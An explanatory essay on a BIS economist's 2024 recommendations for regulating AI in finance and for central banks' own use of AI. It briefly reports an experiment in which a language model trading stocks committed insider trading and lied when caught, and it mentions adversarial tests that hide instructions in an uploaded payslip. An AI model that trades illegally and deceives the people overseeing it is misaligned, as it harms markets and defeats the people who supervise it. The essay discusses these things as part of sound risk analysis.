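# Vatsala Shreeti's policy recommendations for central banks and regulators on AI

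## The author, the institution and the risks at issue in early 2024

Vatsala Shreeti is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel, Switzerland, that serves the world's central banks. Since 2024 she has written, with various co-authors, on how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing finance and what financial authorities should do about it. The first of these texts, a June 2024 working paper by five authors, proposes how to regulate AI in finance. Twelve days later, the BIS released a chapter of its Annual Economic Report urging central banks to use AI themselves. Because both have the BIS name on the cover, readers can easily miss that the chapter is the institution's text while the working paper is its authors' own.

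The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), founded in 1930, is owned by central banks from 63 jurisdictions. By its own account, it supports their pursuit of monetary and financial stability, gives them a place to meet and cooperate, produces research on policy questions and acts as their bank. It cannot make law. Even the decisions of the Basel Committee, the group of bank supervisors that meets at the BIS and writes international banking standards, "do not have legal force" under the committee's charter and rely on its members' commitments. A BIS economist's recommendations to regulators are therefore advice, though regulators can act on them.

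Shreeti received her doctorate from the Toulouse School of Economics in July 2022 and joined the BIS that September. Her BIS biography lists her interests as digital economics and empirical industrial organisation (the study of how firms compete and how markets become concentrated), with a focus on emerging market economies. Much of her work is about payments. The research index EconPapers includes her papers on mobile payments, fast payment systems and big technology companies in finance, and in 2026 she and Daniele Natalizi published *Competition in retail digital payments*. She came to AI as a competition economist, and her later papers on the structure of the AI industry are closer to her training than the 2024 regulatory proposals are.

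### The working paper

*Intelligent financial system* (BIS Working Paper 1194, 2024) has five authors. Shreeti, Iñaki Aldasoro and Leonardo Gambacorta are BIS economists. According to the authors' biographies, Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies the effects of AI on the economy, and Merlin Stein is a doctoral candidate at Oxford who works on the governance of AI models. The paper reflects this mix of backgrounds, drawing on both bank regulation and the literature on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. All five signed the whole paper, so none of its proposals is Shreeti's alone.

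The BIS published the paper on 13 June 2024, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, issued it as Discussion Paper 19181 the same month. On 20 June, Shreeti presented it in Vienna at a workshop held by the bank UniCredit and SUERF, the European Money and Finance Forum. SUERF published a short version as Policy Brief 1060 in December, and the *Journal of Financial Stability* published the article in 2025. The working paper, the Vienna slides and the policy brief all include a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS.

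### Finance as a processor of information

Shreeti and her co-authors start from the idea that a financial system processes information. Knowledge about which firms will prosper and which borrowers will repay is spread among many people. Each acts on what they know by buying, selling, lending or refusing to lend, and these decisions set prices. Others can use those prices to decide where to put their money without knowing everything behind them. The authors call finance the brain of the economy and describe the job of regulation as correcting "brain malfunction".

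On this view AI is the latest in a long line of tools that includes the abacus, double-entry book-keeping and the IBM 650, a 1954 computer that sold well partly because financial firms wanted it. The authors distinguish several generations of software. Rule-based systems follow instructions written by a person, such as "if the price falls this far, sell". In machine learning, a computer instead learns patterns from data, and lenders use it to score credit and detect fraud. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Its main form is the large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. An AI agent plans and acts towards a goal with little human intervention. Developers typically build one by giving a language model a long-term memory and access to tools, so that it can run code, search the internet or place trades.

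The brain metaphor is loose but useful. A price is informative because many people have made separate judgments, and some of their errors cancel out. If they all run the same data through the same model, the market has far fewer independent judgments than participants. The authors do not put it quite this way, but much of their concern about stability fits this argument.

### How similar models move a market

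Firms that adopt machine learning may become more alike for several reasons. Large-scale data collection favours companies that already do it, so a few companies, often big technology firms, hold the datasets on which many models depend. Firms also choose similar algorithms unintentionally, which Shreeti and her co-authors call model herding, and many then react to a signal in the same direction at the same time. Generative AI extends the problem to advice, since automated advisers at rival banks will tell customers much the same thing if they run on the same underlying model. The evidence from modern markets is limited. The main example, given in a footnote, is a 2008 study by Khandani and Lo, who blamed this kind of herding for much of the trouble at hedge funds in 2007. Shreeti and her co-authors illustrate the mechanism itself with a crash twenty years earlier that involved no AI in today's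 sense.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent, the largest one-day fall in its history (Bernhardt and Eckblad, *Stock Market Crash of 1987*). Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", which used a computer model to set how much of their money should be in shares. As prices fell, the model always lowered that amount. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reconstructs what happened next.

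On Wednesday 14 October, reports of a large trade deficit and of a bill to end tax benefits for takeovers pushed share prices down. The models now indicated that insured investors held too much stock. Insurers responded mostly by selling futures, contracts on the later value of a share index, because these were cheaper to trade than the shares. By Friday other investors were also selling futures as a hedge, and futures prices fell below the value of the underlying shares. Index arbitrageurs, who also used computers to trade, bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall to the New York Stock Exchange. The S&P 500 ended the week down more than nine percent. At those prices the models required still more selling, so the insurers went into the weekend with a backlog of sales. Some aggressive institutions had guessed this and wanted to sell before them.

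On Monday many shares opened late and far lower. A short rally ended when the portfolio insurers' models prompted further sales, this time of shares as well as futures. Ten sellers accounted for half of the futures volume outside the market-makers, and many of them provided portfolio insurance. One large institution sold $1.1 billion of stock in thirteen instalments. In 1988 the economist Robert Shiller described the loop in which a fall makes the insurers sell and their sales cause another fall, which makes them sell again.

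Each investor's rule was reasonable on its own, as long as someone else was willing to buy. But each sale also imposed a cost on people who were not party to it, which economists call an externality. A week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

It is less certain how much of the crash the programs explain. Shreeti and her co-authors write that it was "attributed in large part" to them, and describe automatic sell orders triggered when prices fell below a set level. Carlson instead describes insurers running their models periodically and trading in batches, and treats program trading as one suspected factor among several. Margin calls (demands that investors put up more money against losing positions) also drained cash from the market, and order systems ran more than an hour late. The 1987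 crash is therefore good evidence that similar rules can contribute to a fall, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute. Exchanges later adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop steeply.

### Suppliers, opacity and agents

In their policy brief, Shreeti and her co-authors point out that a few big technology companies control AI models, data and computing power. Financial institutions that use AI therefore depend on outside suppliers whose failure would disrupt them, which is known as third-party dependence. Even a bank that spreads its loans across many borrowers can still run its business on one company's model, and a malfunction or cyberattack at one supplier could hit many institutions at once. Supervisors who examine firms individually (microprudential policy) may find every bank sound, because the weakness is visible only to those responsible for the financial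 system as a whole (macroprudential policy).

Opacity makes both herding and dependence harder to spot. Machine learning models combine their inputs in such complicated ways that people often cannot explain a particular prediction. As a result, a customer may be refused a loan without an intelligible reason, and a regulator may notice market manipulation or a build-up of risk too late. Shreeti and her co-authors add that generative AI lets firms use new kinds of data, often with short histories or small samples, and that conclusions drawn from such data may not hold in the rare conditions where they matter most.

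With AI agents, the concern shifts from a model's predictions to its actions. The authors argue that a capable agent with one narrow goal, such as maximising profit, will disregard whatever its instructions leave out, including things an ethical human trader would consider, like market stability. Telling the agent to obey regulations may not be enough, because it could become extremely good at following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

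Their early example is a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. In a simulation, a language model instructed to maximise profits as a stock trader engaged in insider trading, even though it had been informed that this was illegal, and lied about it when caught. The example does not quite fit the argument, because insider trading breaks the letter of the law as well as the spirit. It supports the simpler claim that a model may violate a prohibition it has been informed of. The experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but because it was a simulation that put the model under pressure, it does not show how often a trading agent would do the same in ordinary use.

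Another risk starts outside finance. If AI displaced workers quickly, households could default on their debts and lenders would bear the losses. The authors cite the mechanisation of American farming in the 1920s as a precedent. By their account, it displaced more than a tenth of the workforce from agriculture and led to widespread mortgage defaults. This is one scenario they consider. In another, benign one, productivity rises without much disruption. They noted in 2024 that recent data showed no large-scale disruption yet.

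Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) have since given a similar list in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, naming concentration, model uniformity, difficulties of monitoring, overreliance and speed as features of AI that "could amplify risks in the financial system". This agreement about mechanisms doesn't show how large any of the risks is.

### AI agents and the crisis of 2008

In an appendix, Shreeti and her co-authors ask whether the 2008 financial crisis would have been more severe if AI agents had already been part of the economy. They take six contributors to the crisis from the academic literature, leaving out causes such as housing policy that were too specific to their time, and consider how agents might have affected each one. They expect agents would have had little effect on two, poor risk-sharing and weak oversight of rating agencies, and a conditional effect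 on the other four.

| Contributor to the 2008 crisis | What AI agents might have done | What the outcome depends on | Progress as the authors saw it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate risk assessment | Taken in more information, but with correlated, biased or manipulated results | Correlation and harmful interaction between agents | Not much: few developers, similar data and training |
| Complexity that hindered oversight | Added complexity, though regulators could use AI too | Visibility into what agents are doing | Mostly "black-box" systems |
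| Interconnected institutions | Formed opaque global links, or spotted dangerous links beforehand | Effective oversight or circuit breakers | Rules on interconnectedness since 2008, few on AI |
| Misaligned incentives | Served the public interest better or worse than human professionals | Alignment of the agents | Mostly unsolved |

They conclude that extensive use of agents could make a crisis more likely or worse. This conclusion rests on reasoning, as the appendix contains no simulation and no estimate of losses or probabilities. Three of the four rows in its table also allow for agents that help. An agent that notices how exposed banks are to one another, for example, might have been useful in 2007. The table is more useful as a list of things to check than as a forecast, and its last column, which briefly judges the state of the field, becomes outdated fastest.

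The authors also wrote that the use of agents with open goals and limited human intervention "is still minimal", and saw this as a chance to deploy them responsibly. They gave no figure against which to measure later growth. Their examples of advanced models were GPT-4 and Claude 3, and prototypes of the new agents existed mainly in programming, so the remark is too old to describe finance at the end of 2026. Research on financial uses has since moved on. RePEc's list of works citing the paper includes a 2025 study by Aldasoro and Ajit Desai of AI agents for cash management in payment systems, a much narrower job than the open-ended goals in the appendix. The case for acting early depended on agents being rare, because supervisors could then insist on visibility and oversight before firms came to rely on them. These safeguards become harder to add as more banks and funds hand decisions to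 agents without them.

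## The June 2024 working paper on how to regulate AI in finance

Shreeti and her co-authors would have regulators step in only when a risk from AI is an externality that affects financial stability, market integrity, competition, data privacy or consumer protection. A bank whose trading system deepens a market crash meets this condition because outsiders bear some of the losses. Shreeti and her co-authors would leave it to the market to deal with a bank that loses customers because its chatbot is slow and irritating, or a firm that has trouble adopting new technology. They worry that broader rules would stifle innovation.

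The test is hard to apply because an externality falls on someone outside the transaction, but a borrower whom a lender misleads is a party to it. Economists usually defend consumer protection on the ground that sellers know more than buyers, and competition law on the ground that large firms can abuse their market power. Shreeti and her co-authors treat both as matters of externalities, so in practice the test depends mostly on their list of five goals. Even with the list, some cases are unclear. They mention Air Canada, which was held responsible for false information that its chatbot gave a customer. That could count as poor service or as a consumer protection failure, and the working paper has no rule for deciding.

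The authors also want regulators to act before harm appears. They argue that AI is advancing quickly and the effects of complex models are hard to predict, so regulators will struggle to write good rules in a hurry once something has gone wrong. They suggest, for example, evaluating models in advance for systemic, national security and societal risks. This is somewhat at odds with the externality test, since a regulator can't easily show that a harm falls on third parties before anyone knows what the harm is. Their solution is to agree on general principles early and apply them throughout a system's life.

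The paper lists eight principles for regulating AI. AI should benefit society and the environment, be transparent, have someone accountable for it, treat people fairly, protect their privacy, be safe and secure, leave critical decisions open to human judgment, and work reliably. The list condenses earlier ones from the EU, the Chinese government, the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

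These principles can conflict, and resolving a conflict takes more detail than a list of principles can supply. For example, a lender needs data on ethnicity to find out whether a credit model discriminates by ethnicity, but privacy law restricts such data. The EU had to settle this conflict in 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), new amendments let developers and users of AI process such data to detect bias where strictly necessary. They must first consider less sensitive or synthetic data, and must delete the sensitive data promptly.

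### The regulatory grid

Shreeti and her co-authors turn principles into measures using four tasks from NIST's risk management framework: govern, map, measure and manage. They apply each task to three stages in the life of an AI system.

| Task | Design and training | Deployment and use | Longer-term diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern: promote good practice | Developer guidelines; a defined range of operation | Checklists before launch; stepwise roll-out | Skills for regulators and industry; understanding public perception |
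| Map: create visibility | Technical documentation; access to information | Foreseeable impacts; visibility into AI agents | Coordinated labelling; monitoring of global adoption |
| Measure: evaluate risks and capabilities | Capability evaluations; third-party audits | Incident sharing; adversarial and stress tests | Economic impacts; changes in whole sectors |
| Manage: establish incentives | A market for AI assurance; registration of high-risk uses | "Red lines"; clear liability | Redistributive policies; competition and the ability to switch suppliers |

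A red line is something the system must never do. In adversarial testing, people try to make the system misbehave before criminals do. Incident sharing lets one firm learn from another's failure, which matters more when both use the same model. The paper also lists war-gaming, in which officials and firms rehearse a crisis.

Shreeti and her co-authors say that most of the table's entries come from existing rules and proposals. They add the arrangement, and its most useful feature is the third column, which leaves room for system-wide risks that checks on single products miss.

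### A chatbot for loans

An appendix to the paper describes a chatbot that answers questions about loan applications, uses connected tools to check a customer's identity and creditworthiness, and e-mails personalised offers. A diagram shows its safeguards. The steps below are an illustration based on the entries in the grid, and their details do not come from the paper.

At the design stage, the bank would define what the chatbot is for, perhaps personal loans up to a fixed amount for residents of one country. It would document the data behind the credit-scoring tool. An outside auditor could then submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in sex or ethnic background and compare the scores. The bank would also register the scoring function as a high-risk use.

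A stepwise roll-out might begin with a chatbot that only answers questions. It would then score applicants while a loan officer still made each decision, and the bank would compare its scores with the officer's decisions. The chatbot would start to send offers by itself only if the results were satisfactory. Meanwhile, testers would try to persuade it to skip the identity check, or hide instructions to it in an uploaded payslip. One sensible red line would be that the chatbot never makes an offer after a failed identity check, whatever explanation the customer gives.

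The bank would also log which tools the chatbot used and what data it drew on, so that staff could trace the reason for a refusal. Without this log, the bank could hardly explain AI decisions clearly or let customers challenge and correct the wrong ones, both of which the same five authors ask for in their later policy brief, *Financial intelligence* (2024). If the chatbot quoted a false interest rate, the bank would warn other lenders that use the model. Clear liability rules would settle beforehand whether the bank or its supplier pays.

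Once many lenders use similar chatbots, a model that wrongly rejects an applicant may do so at every bank that uses it. A bank cannot discover this by testing its own system, so most of the work in the third column is for public authorities, although the grid does not separate their tasks from those of firms.

### Planning for mass displacement

"Redistributive economic policies" is an odd entry in a scheme for regulating finance. It comes from the more disruptive of the two economic scenarios that Shreeti and her co-authors consider, in which AI agents reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do essentially every cognitive task that humans can do. Displaced workers cannot simply move to new jobs, because machines may be just as good at those. Output grows very fast while the value of human labour falls.

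Household defaults are only one way the damage would reach lenders. Established companies would lose revenue to new firms built around AI, and some would default too. Faster growth and rising prices could push interest rates up "by an order of magnitude", or roughly tenfold, and borrowers who had been keeping up might no longer be able to pay. Governments depend heavily on taxes on labour, so their revenue would shrink and investors might begin to doubt that they could repay their debts. Countries far from the forefront of AI would fall behind, and political unrest could make all of these problems worse.

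The authors don't give this scenario a probability or a date. They cite separate work by Korinek in which AGI arrives within five or twenty years, and note that slower change and better policy would soften the effects. They base their case for contingency plans partly on the mechanisation of farming in the 1920s, which they link to the 1929 financial crisis, and partly on a growing view among technology experts and business leaders that AI may be even more transformative.

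The authors do not set out a plan for redistribution. In this scenario, the state loses its main source of revenue just as it needs to spend much more. Governments might instead tax capital or AI companies, whose incomes would be rising, but the authors do not discuss which taxes could fill the gap. Central banks and bank supervisors cannot levy taxes, but supervisors could act on a suggestion in *Financial intelligence* that regulators stress-test different scenarios for how capable AI becomes, how widely firms adopt it and how similar their systems are. They could add a sharp fall in wages to the scenarios against which they already test banks' capital.

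### Three regulatory models and their later fate

Shreeti and her co-authors rely on *Digital Empires* (2023) by the legal scholar Anu Bradford for their survey of existing regulation. Bradford describes the American model as market-driven, emphasising innovation and self-regulation. The Chinese model is state-driven and uses technology for political objectives while promoting the industry. The European model is rights-driven and prioritises protecting individuals and society. Shreeti and her co-authors saw the three models moving towards the same principles and "rather similar operationalisations" of them.

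The paper's evidence from the United States soon went out of date. The paper described a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, then voluntary commitments by AI companies, then an executive order in late 2023 that set more than 25 federal agencies to work on AI-related harms. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and he could undo so much at once because, as the paper had noted, Congress had passed no significant AI legislation. NIST's framework, the source of the grid's four tasks, survived the revocation because it predates the order and is voluntary, which also means that no American bank has to follow it.

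In 2018, China issued guidelines for financial institutions that address the fear of herding. According to the paper, they required institutions to file their algorithms, disclose risks and provide for manual intervention, so that automated decisions would not amplify market swings. Later Chinese rules cover AI-generated content more generally. Since September 2025, providers have had to label such content, which is one of the measures in the grid. The comprehensive AI law that the paper described as under way had not passed by the end of 2025.

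The EU has the most detailed law of the three, but it has postponed the part that matters most for lending. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The obligations for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). The Commission explained that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that specify what companies should do and what authorities should check. Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

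The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Orrick adds that the requirements will apply to systems already on the market by then only if they are substantially modified afterwards, and that systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private bank could therefore launch a scoring system in November 2027 and stay outside the requirements until it substantially changes the system, which falls far short of regulation that acts before harm appears. Some duties already apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the transparency rules, which generally require that people be told they are dealing with a machine.

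European law also offers a way to check the chatbot example. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat its functions differently:

- Helping applicants understand and complete a form is not high-risk, as long as the help plays no part in the credit assessment.
- Spotting forged identity papers counts as fraud detection, which is exempt.
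- Assessing a person's creditworthiness for a mortgage or ordinary consumer loan is high-risk.
- Personalised marketing offers are not high-risk if the sorting of customers behind them plays no part in assessing creditworthiness.

A chatbot that does all of this as one system is high-risk as a whole, according to the law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. This gives banks a reason to split it into separate systems. The draft also doesn't count loans for leisure or travel as essential services, so a system that scores applicants only for those loans would not be classed as high-risk, even if it worked the same way as a high-risk one.

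The larger gap concerns the financial system as a whole. The European Parliament noted in a resolution on AI in finance that the Act defines two high-risk uses for the sector: credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Both concern a person's access to a service. Trading algorithms are not on the list, and the European Commission also excludes systems that banks use only to monitor their credit exposures or calculate their capital requirements. The high-risk rules therefore protect loan applicants from unfair models but are not designed to address the danger of many institutions using the same model.

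The predicted convergence has been partial at best. China and the EU both require labels on AI-generated content, and versions of the eight principles circulate everywhere. But agreement on principles was a poor predictor of what governments would enforce, or when. The United States withdrew its main federal instrument imposing binding duties, and the EU postponed its own.

### The case for common standards

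The paper calls in particular for countries to share rules on AI governance and methods for assessing the risk of a model. Without common rules, a financial firm can move an activity to wherever supervision is lightest (regulatory arbitrage), while the losses from a failure still cross borders. Common methods would let a supervisor in one country use test results from another. The paper adds that these methods must allow for models that keep learning, since a system can pass a test and behave differently a year later.

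The venues suggested in the working paper are general bodies and initiatives, such as the G7's Hiroshima Process and the UN's advisory body on AI, none of which sets financial standards. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, published a report on AI and financial stability in November 2024. It listed much the same vulnerabilities as the working paper: dependence on outside suppliers, correlated market behaviour, cyber attacks and weak model governance. The FSB asked authorities to monitor adoption more closely and to check whether their existing rules were adequate. There is agreement on what to monitor, but regulators are still some way from a common standard that a supervisor could apply to a bank.

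### Decisions left to regulators

The grid leaves practical questions open for a supervisor who wants to adopt it. Shreeti and her co-authors recommend red lines without saying where to draw them, and a stepwise roll-out without saying what result should allow the next step. They don't say how large a bank must be before it needs an outside audit. They also don't rank the entries, so an agency that can afford only three has no guidance on which to choose. Nor do they estimate what any measure would cost, which is a real omission given their concern about stifling innovation. An audit that a global bank could easily afford might lead a small lender to give up on AI or buy a finished product from one of the dominant suppliers.

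Legislators have had to answer some of these questions. Orrick reports that under the EU amendments, companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover or assets below a cap can use simpler documentation and face tailored limits on penalties. The thresholds are debatable, but a company can tell whether it qualifies.

The working paper also does not name an authority to carry out each task. A loan chatbot could interest a bank supervisor, a data protection office, a consumer agency and a competition authority, and each might assume that another was watching. The EU amendments make the EU's central AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists financial institutions among the exceptions, for which national authorities remain responsible. In Ireland, William Fry names the central bank as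 the authority that financial firms will have to satisfy.

The authors write that "much remains to be empirically tested and validated", and the working paper does not test whether any measure in the grid reduces harm. Some measures would be fairly easy to study. For example, a supervisor could give several banks the same invented loan applications and see how often their models make the same mistakes. The results would show how far herding in credit decisions is already a problem, and whether audits of one bank at a time would miss it.

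## Central banks as users of AI in the two BIS texts of June 2024

Supervisors can also use AI themselves. Shreeti and her co-authors cover this in only two pages of the working paper, and they expect AI to be more useful in microprudential supervision than in macroprudential policy. They add that authorities may have to use AI because regulated firms produce so much data.

Shreeti and her co-authors take most of their argument from Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) explain that a supervisor of individual banks has ample data, its rules rarely change while a decision is pending, and its mistakes have minor consequences. These conditions suit machine learning. Shreeti and her co-authors suggest that supervisors could use it to predict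 which institutions will fail or to spot market manipulation, and could automate repetitive parts of regulatory reporting with generative AI. In 2024 they thought routine use of the more sophisticated risk models was still far away.

### Five obstacles in macroprudential policy

Data on crises are scarce. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. A crisis model therefore has only a handful of cases per country to learn from, while a fraud model can have thousands. Authorities also keep their data separate. In 2008, nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit (securities built from bundles of loans).

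Crises also differ in their details. The 2008 crisis spread through subprime mortgages inside structured credit, and supervisors learned only afterwards which data they could have used to see it coming. A system that monitored everything in advance would produce mostly false alarms.

The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that people change their behaviour when policy changes. A pattern in past data may therefore disappear once a regulator acts on it. Suppose a regulator uses a model to find that banks with a lot of overnight borrowing tend to fail, and then caps such borrowing. Banks might borrow for two nights instead. Overnight borrowing would then drop, but the danger would stay much the same.

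Macroprudential objectives are also unclear. "Maintain financial stability" does not specify which bank to rescue or who should bear the losses. In severe crises politicians take charge, sometimes because existing law blocks a solution. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the Swiss resolution of Credit Suisse as an example.

The last obstacle is that an AI system may reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. Danielsson and Uthemann cite EURISKO, a program that beat its human competitors at a naval wargame in the 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships to keep the rest of its fleet manoeuvrable. Similarly, a system told only to prevent bank failures could advise banks to stop lending.

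Shreeti and her co-authors reply that people have found ways to deal with these problems and that more advanced AI may too. It could learn from individual transactions, news and simulated crises, and look for patterns that crises share. If it could reason about cause and effect, it might predict how banks would respond to a new rule. Better alignment techniques might let regulators give it clear objectives.

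The reply is plausible for some obstacles but weak for others. A system that reasons well about banks' responses would help with the Lucas critique, although the banks would have such systems too. But the choice of who bears the losses in a crisis is political, and a better model cannot make it legitimate. The working paper is also inconsistent on this point, because its table of risks includes the "inherent unsuitability of AI agents for aspects of macroprudential policies", which better technology would not remove.

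### What the BIS advised central banks to do

Four economists, including Shreeti's co-author Leonardo Gambacorta, reviewed central banks' use of AI in *Artificial intelligence in central banking* (BIS Bulletin 84, 2024), five months before the working paper. They reported that central banks had adopted machine learning early for statistics, economic analysis, payments oversight and supervision, "with considerable success", and recommended that central banks share knowledge and expertise. Like the working paper, the bulletin gives only its authors' views.

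In *Artificial intelligence and the economy*, Chapter III of its June 2024 annual report, the BIS urges central banks to "raise their game" both in understanding how AI affects the economy and in using AI themselves.

Statistics is one of the most practical uses of AI for central banks. They collect very large datasets from banks and companies, and some of the entries are wrong. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a BIS report to the G20, describes how central banks look for errors with an "isolation forest", an algorithm that picks out entries it can easily separate from the rest. Staff check the suspicious entries, and their feedback improves the algorithm.

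Nowcasting means estimating the current state of the economy before official figures appear. Data on hiring or consumer spending arrive late, but news reports and company statements appear every day, and a language model can turn them into numbers. The BIS gives the example of the Beige Book, in which the US Federal Reserve summarises what business contacts say about local conditions. An algorithm picks out the sentences about supply chains and scores their tone to produce an up-to-date index of bottlenecks, which helps to predict inflation. Language models can also forecast a series directly, by predicting the next number much as they predict the next word. Central banks could use one such model for several forecasts that now need specialised models.

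The BIS describes a neural network (a layered machine learning model) that estimates the causes of inflation. Researchers first use economic theory to choose four causes: past inflation, expected inflation, international prices and the output gap, which measures how far the economy is from its normal capacity. The network then estimates how much each cause contributes, using detailed industry data as well as national totals. Because researchers choose the causes, economists can interpret the result more easily than an ordinary neural network forecast.

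The BIS agrees with the working paper that AI alone can do only so much for financial stability, because crises are rare and unique. It proposes combining AI with human experts, who could use it to build early warning indicators. *Central banks ‘must prepare for profound impact of AI’* (Jones, 2024), a press report from the day of release, emphasised that the BIS sees the same limit in monetary policy and thinks AI should not replace people in setting interest rates.

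Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that this division of labour would last. As an AI system gives good advice on simple tasks, people trust it with harder ones, until there may be no practical alternative to accepting its advice. To keep its experts making the decisions, a central bank would have to make sure they can still analyse a problem without the system.

### Project Aurora

The most developed example in the chapter is Project Aurora, an experiment on money laundering by the BIS Innovation Hub, which tests new technology for central banks. Banks now mostly look for laundering with fixed rules, such as one that triggers an alert for a large cash deposit. The BIS reports that it is not uncommon for at least 95 percent of these alerts to be false. Criminals can also stay below the thresholds by splitting a sum into many small transfers. In addition, each bank sees only its own part of a chain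 of transfers. If money moves from Bank A to Bank B and then to Bank C, Bank A sees only the first transfer.

The Innovation Hub worked with synthetic data, meaning artificial payments that imitate real ones and include simulated laundering. It trained several models on known laundering cases and then had them estimate how likely laundering was in payments they had not seen. It compared the models with the traditional rules in three scenarios:

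- Each financial institution sees only its own transactions.
- Institutions within one country pool their data.
- Institutions in several countries pool their data.

Machine learning did better than the rules, and pooling made it more effective. Graph neural networks, which analyse the connections between accounts, performed best. According to the BIS, Aurora's approach found up to three times more cases involving complex schemes and produced up to 80 percent fewer false alarms. For a bank with 1,000 alerts, 950 of them false, an 80 percent reduction would leave 190 false alerts, and about one alert in five would be real instead of one in twenty.

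Pooling payment data threatens privacy, so the Innovation Hub also tested ways to protect it. One method combined the data in encrypted form. In another, called federated learning, countries train a model together without sending their data abroad.

The results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation. Its designers could include only the kinds of laundering they knew how to imitate, and real criminals would change their methods once banks adopted the new models. The Lucas critique therefore also applies here, although banks see far more laundering than crises and can retrain their models. The BIS cites some evidence from real payments, in work on Canada's high-value payment system where machine learning improved the detection of anomalies, though an anomaly is not necessarily a crime. Data protection law and the lack of common data standards would also make a real version of Aurora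 difficult. The project's second phase was still under way in October 2025.

Synthetic data would be less useful for predicting crises. In a note to the chapter, the BIS explains that producing such data usually requires knowing the process that generates the real data, which nobody knows for financial crises. Models that keep learning from synthetic data also lose information about rare events. This is a direct objection to Shreeti and her co-authors' hope that AI could learn from simulated crises.

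### Models, data and a community of practice

A central bank that wants to use AI must decide whether to buy a model or develop one. The BIS observes that an outside model may cost less, at least at first, and benefits from the supplier's expertise. But the central bank then knows less about how the model works and depends on one of a few companies. Developing a model in-house gives it more control but requires high initial spending on computers and staff.

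Central banks can also adapt an open model, one whose code and parameters are freely available. In one project, researchers retrained open models on central bankers' speeches and research papers. The BIS reports that the models' accuracy with monetary terminology rose from roughly 50–60 percent to about 90 percent. Other institutions can use a model that one has already adapted, so the choice between buying and building depends partly on whether they cooperate.

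Neither option helps much if the data are bad. The Innovation Hub found that inconsistent data from different institutions were a problem for Aurora and for Ellipse, a project that alerts supervisors to relevant news. The BIS therefore advises central banks to adopt rules for choosing and monitoring both data and algorithms, with quality control and regular audits. It emphasises metadata, which describe such things as a dataset's source, definitions and units. If one country reports loans in thousands and another in millions, a model may treat the difference in units as a difference in lending unless the metadata specify the units. The chapter recommends international metadata standards, including Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange (SDMX), so that machines can read the metadata.

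Central banks would share much of this work in what the BIS calls a "community of practice". They could buy commercial data together, train staff at joint workshops, publish code in common repositories and exchange adapted models. Small institutions would gain most. Central banks can work together on a model without showing one another their data, so confidentiality need not prevent cooperation. There is a precedent in the international banking statistics they have compiled through the BIS since the 1970s.

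The BIS warns that financial institutions may destabilise markets by relying on the same few algorithms, yet it encourages central banks to share models. The chapter does not address the risk that if a shared model failed to detect a danger, every authority that used it could miss it too. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities run alternative systems from several suppliers, trained on different data. Central banks could share code and standards freely and still keep some independent models for judging systemic risk.

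### How the two texts differ

The BIS drew on the working paper for the chapter. A note cites it for the estimate that the computing power of AI systems doubles every six months. The chapter's first table, on the opportunities and risks of AI in payments, lending, insurance and asset management, is marked "Adapted from Aldasoro, Gambacorta, Korinek, Shreeti and Stein (2024)". A later note defines AI agents in almost the same words as the working paper, without citing it. The chapter's recommendations, however, are largely different from the working paper's.

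| Subject | Working paper | BIS chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | How to regulate firms that use AI | How central banks can use AI |
| What countries should share | Governance rules and methods of assessing risk | Data, code, models and experience |
| AI in macroprudential policy | Future systems may overcome today's limits | Experts should work alongside AI |
| Statistics, monetary analysis and data governance | No detailed advice | Detailed advice |
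| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | A scenario that deserves contingency plans | A question to set aside |

The advice on cooperation covers both common rules and code sharing between central banks. Common rules would bind banks and other firms, and governments would have to agree on and enforce them, whereas central banks can share code with each other without any new law. The two kinds of cooperation could support each other, since supervisors who build models themselves will be better at examining a bank's models.

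In its chapter, the BIS mentions the debate about AGI only briefly, because current AI is useful "irrespective of whether AGI can be attained". That is reasonable in a guide to existing tools, but a central bank that followed only the chapter would have no plan for the mass defaults and lost tax revenue in the working paper's disruptive scenario.

### What central banks had adopted

The most detailed figures come from a survey by the Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central banks that works on statistics under the auspices of the BIS. The survey collected answers from 60 jurisdictions between September and November 2024. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88 percent of the central banks used generative AI, especially to write text and code. Only 25 percent had several AI applications in full production.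 Most of the others were running pilots or had a few uses in production.

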